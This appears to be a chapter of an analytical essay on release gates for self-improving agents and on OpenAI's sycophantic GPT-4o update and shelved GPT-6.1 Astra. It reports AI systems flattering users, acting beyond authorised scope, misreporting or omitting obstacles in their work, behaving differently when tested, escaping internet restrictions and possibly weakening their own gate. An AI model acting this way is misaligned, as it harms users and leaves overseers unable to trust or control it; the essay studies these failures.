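If an agent starts at 30 percent error and the best model it can reach has 10 percent error, it can make at most 20 improvements of one percentage point each.

A similar limit applies to any gate that uses a fixed measure with a maximum. An accuracy score can rise by two points at most 50 times, so most improvements in an endless series must be smaller, and they must shrink toward zero. By Wu and colleagues' formula, detecting a gain of 0.2 points at the thousandth attempt would take about 14 million observations. The total risk can stay bounded forever, but useful gains on a fixed test will eventually run out. To keep making large gains, a system needs new tasks or a new measure, and the guarantee that performance never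 falls on the old measure does not extend to the new one.

To use the capacity gate, designers need a way to calculate the flexibility of everything the agent might build, and limiting each design separately does not limit all of them together. The agent may also benefit from weakening the gate, so designers have to either keep the gate out of the agent's reach or apply the gate's rule to every change to the gate itself. The paper does not claim to have solved this problem.

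### When a change alters its own test

A change can also alter the conditions in which the agent works. Suppose a customer service agent becomes better at billing questions, and customers start bringing it harder ones. The tasks used to justify the change are then no longer typical of its work. Wu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this shift, because it assumes the measure and the source of tasks stay the same.

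Sengupta's design for self-editing software agents tries to allow for it. The language model stays frozen, and the agent may change only the program around it and a small component that chooses between written strategies. To test a change to the program, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts a penalty for how far the change has shifted the distribution of rewards. The penalty depends on ε, which here measures how strongly changes in the agent affect its environment and is unrelated to the ε above.

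Each statistical tool in this gate has a published proof, but Sengupta says their combination does not. No one has yet proved that the total risk stays within budget when the agent proposes its own changes, which may exploit weaknesses in the test, and when those changes shift the tasks. The correction works only if the designer knows an upper limit on ε. The gate also widens its margin when the incumbent's results show a trend, but the test for trends assumes that the agent did not cause them. The pass mark can also be slightly below zero, so small losses could add up, as they do in bio-creep.

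Sengupta accepts that the gate may abstain indefinitely, and reduces the downside by separating the decision to submit a solution from the decision to adopt the program that produced it. If a rejected version of the program solves a software problem well, the system can still submit that solution while keeping the old program.

Sengupta left the gate for changes to the program out of the main experiments because it took too long. On 52 software problems, the other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs.

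## Two release decisions at OpenAI: the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra

Sengupta's gate can keep an old program in place indefinitely, but a company that sells a model has to satisfy customers and match competitors. Its managers also use judgment as well as test results. OpenAI has publicly explained two of its release decisions. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts and withdrew it within days. In September 2026, it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests found faults.

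### What changed in GPT-4o

The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data.

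Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal takes 3 points from a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 1.2. Flattery still loses points with one or two of the changes, but gains 0.6 with all three. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, so OpenAI also needed a test of the combined model that could detect flattery.

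An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A user who enjoys hearing that a risky plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

### What the tests covered

OpenAI did test the combined model before release.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
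|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI describes no failure |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

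None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's written principles for its models discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet contributed tests to the release process. The expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

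The update had good scores, but a few experienced people felt uneasy about it, and OpenAI's managers then had to decide whether to hold it back. They launched it, mainly because the users who had tried it responded well. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

### Strong evidence about a different question

OpenAI's account gives no figures for the user test, so suppose users made 10,000 side-by-side comparisons and preferred the new version in 52 percent. If users had no preference, a result at least that high would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100,000. This would be strong evidence that users preferred the new version, but it would not show whether its advice was honest or good for them.

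User approval was a poor measure of sycophancy for two further reasons. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and then counted the same kind of rating in its favour, so the test was not independent of the training. A flattering model also influences the people who rate it. The A/B test therefore could not settle whether the model was sycophantic.

A good result in such a test can even slightly raise the chance that an update is sycophantic. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that 95 percent of sycophantic updates and 80 percent of sound ones do well with users. An update that does well then has about a 12 percent chance of being sycophantic, up from 10 percent.

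### Three days in use

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, engineers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

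OpenAI could therefore return to the incumbent quickly, which usually lowers the harm H in the break-even rule. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, some of whom asked it for deeply personal advice, and restoring the old model could not undo decisions that people had already made. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people were harmed, so the size of H is unknown.

### When a vague warning should hold a launch

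Before this episode, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. Afterwards it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. A proxy measurement or a qualitative warning could now be enough to block one, even if the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

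One objection is that a rule like this could block almost any release. Testers have personal tastes, and those used to the old model may dislike a harmless change in style. A complaint that a model feels "off" is also hard to disprove.

An example with invented numbers shows when to act on such a warning. Suppose again that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of faulty updates and 20 percent of sound ones. If a faulty release does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, then under the break-even rule the company should launch only if the update has at least an 80 percent chance of being sound. That chance is about 95 percent if the testers raise no warning and 75 percent if they do, so the company should launch unless they raise one.

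Three in four of these warnings would still concern sound updates, so a permanent veto would block many improvements. A better response is to delay the launch and test for the suspected fault. For GPT-4o, testers could have described several hundred plainly bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each version approved of them. If such a test caught 90 percent of faulty updates and wrongly flagged 10 percent of sound ones, about 70 percent of the delayed updates would pass, and 96 percent of those would be sound.

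This works only if somebody can turn the unease into a specific question. OpenAI's testers had noticed a change in tone, but someone would still have had to ask whether the model was now agreeing with people when it shouldn't. The GPT-4o case is a good argument for asking that kind of question, but it doesn't show how often testers' doubts are right, because OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

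### The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

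OpenAI confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of what the user had authorised and on telling the user what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays more of the *Journal*'s findings. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission or relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. Unapproved or unsafe actions are worse when the model doesn't report them accurately. For example, if an agent deletes a shared folder it was only supposed to tidy, the owner may be able to restore it, but only if the agent reports the deletion.

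The model had improved in another respect: it was less inclined to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. Persistence makes an agent more useful for fixing a hard bug, but more dangerous if it lacks permission to proceed. A gate that counted only completed tasks might therefore have favoured GPT-6.1, much as one of So and colleagues' gates favoured deleting safeguards that slowed an agent down.

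OpenAI had much stronger evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra than against the GPT-4o update it released in 2025. Some testers had doubts about the update that nobody had checked, and OpenAI overruled them. For GPT-6.1, it had test results that showed particular faults, and the model was more deceptive than the one already in use. In acceptance-gate terms, GPT-6.1 failed its test, while GPT-4o passed tests that did not cover its main fault. Shelving GPT-6.1 is therefore a poor example of caution under weak evidence. The GPT-4o decision was harder because the evidence against launching was weaker.

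The faults found in GPT-6.1 fall under deception and reliability, two categories that OpenAI had promised to treat as possible grounds for blocking a release. By September 2026, OpenAI had also described an alignment evaluation (a check on whether a model acts as its makers intend) that could block a model even before staff used it. This is consistent with OpenAI having learned from GPT-4o, but recent incidents may have mattered more. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 September, another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said that agent was not GPT-6.1, and its decision to pause training after the incident was separate from its decision to shelve GPT-6.1.

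### GPT-6.2 and a moving standard

GPT-6 Astra stayed in use, and on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not specify whether OpenAI repaired the withheld model or built GPT-6.2 separately. OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 may share part of the fault that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The card's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 as about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, an agent might report that a program is finished without mentioning that one of the checks would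 not run.

OpenAI could reasonably have judged this fault milder than GPT-6.1's, or decided that other improvements outweighed it. It could also have lowered its standard. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the news reports on GPT-6.1 give no scores to compare. According to the summary, GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. As thezvi argues, similar scores may then hide a decline, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

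GPT-6 Astra is an imperfect standard for comparison. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. If OpenAI compared each model only with the last one, small losses could add up, as they do in bio-creep. But these findings come from different tests and do not establish such a trend.

### What a withheld release costs

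Users who would have had GPT-6.1 in October waited until 17 November for GPT-6.2, a delay of between two and a half and seven weeks. The delay is a rough measure of what they lost, because GPT-6.2 may not do everything that GPT-6.1 would have done, and OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway. Users would probably have lost less if OpenAI had held back the GPT-4o update for a targeted test, since it was a modest revision of a model they already had.

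OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks that year because it paused its work after the Hugging Face attack and then took extra time over safety, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

Competitors may keep going while a company pauses. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, its main rival, Anthropic, maintained that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. By November, OpenAI had postponed its listing until the next year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic was days from listing. Bloomberg does not link the postponement to the shelved model, and no public information shows how many customers OpenAI lost by waiting.

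A company that releases a bad model hears about it quickly, as OpenAI did within three days in 2025. The benefits lost by withholding a model are much harder to see. Suppose GPT-6.1 would have saved each of 100,000 business customers two hours a week. A five-week delay would have meant a million extra hours of work, but customers could not have complained, because they would not have known the model could save them time.

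The company can estimate some of this loss by running both models on the same recorded tasks. If the withheld model completed 50 more tasks in every 1,000 and took 10 more unauthorised actions, withholding it would be justified as long as one such action did more harm than five completed tasks did good. The test would put the gains and harms on the same scale, though it cannot capture everything customers would do with a new model.

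### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI designed most of these tests, ran them and decided what counted as passing. In its accounts of GPT-4o, OpenAI is unusually frank about a mistake, but it does not give the evaluation scores, the number of uneasy testers or the strength of their objections. Outside reviewers have had to work from such statements. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), for instance, uses publicly reported information to compare what OpenAI said about sycophancy with what it did.

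Even less is public about GPT-6.1. Jain said it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the *Journal* did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how large the decline was or whether cost and competition also influenced the decision.

System cards usually accompany a launch, so there can be less public evidence about a model that a company decides not to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. It includes evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. A similar document for GPT-6.1 would let outsiders compare the unreleased model with those released before and after it.

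These two cases also aren't enough to estimate how often OpenAI makes the wrong decision. Both became news because something had gone wrong, while smooth launches and unannounced delays attract less attention. Estimating the rate of bad launches requires knowing the total number of launches, and estimating the rate of mistaken refusals requires knowing how the refused models would have performed.

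OpenAI has updated GPT-4o too few times to give a reliable estimate of how often its updates fail. The company had made five major updates to the model in about a year. If the April update was one of the five, the other four were sound and all five had the same chance of failing, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent. There is no such count for refusals to release a model, and nobody outside the company can say whether GPT-6.1 would have done more good than harm.
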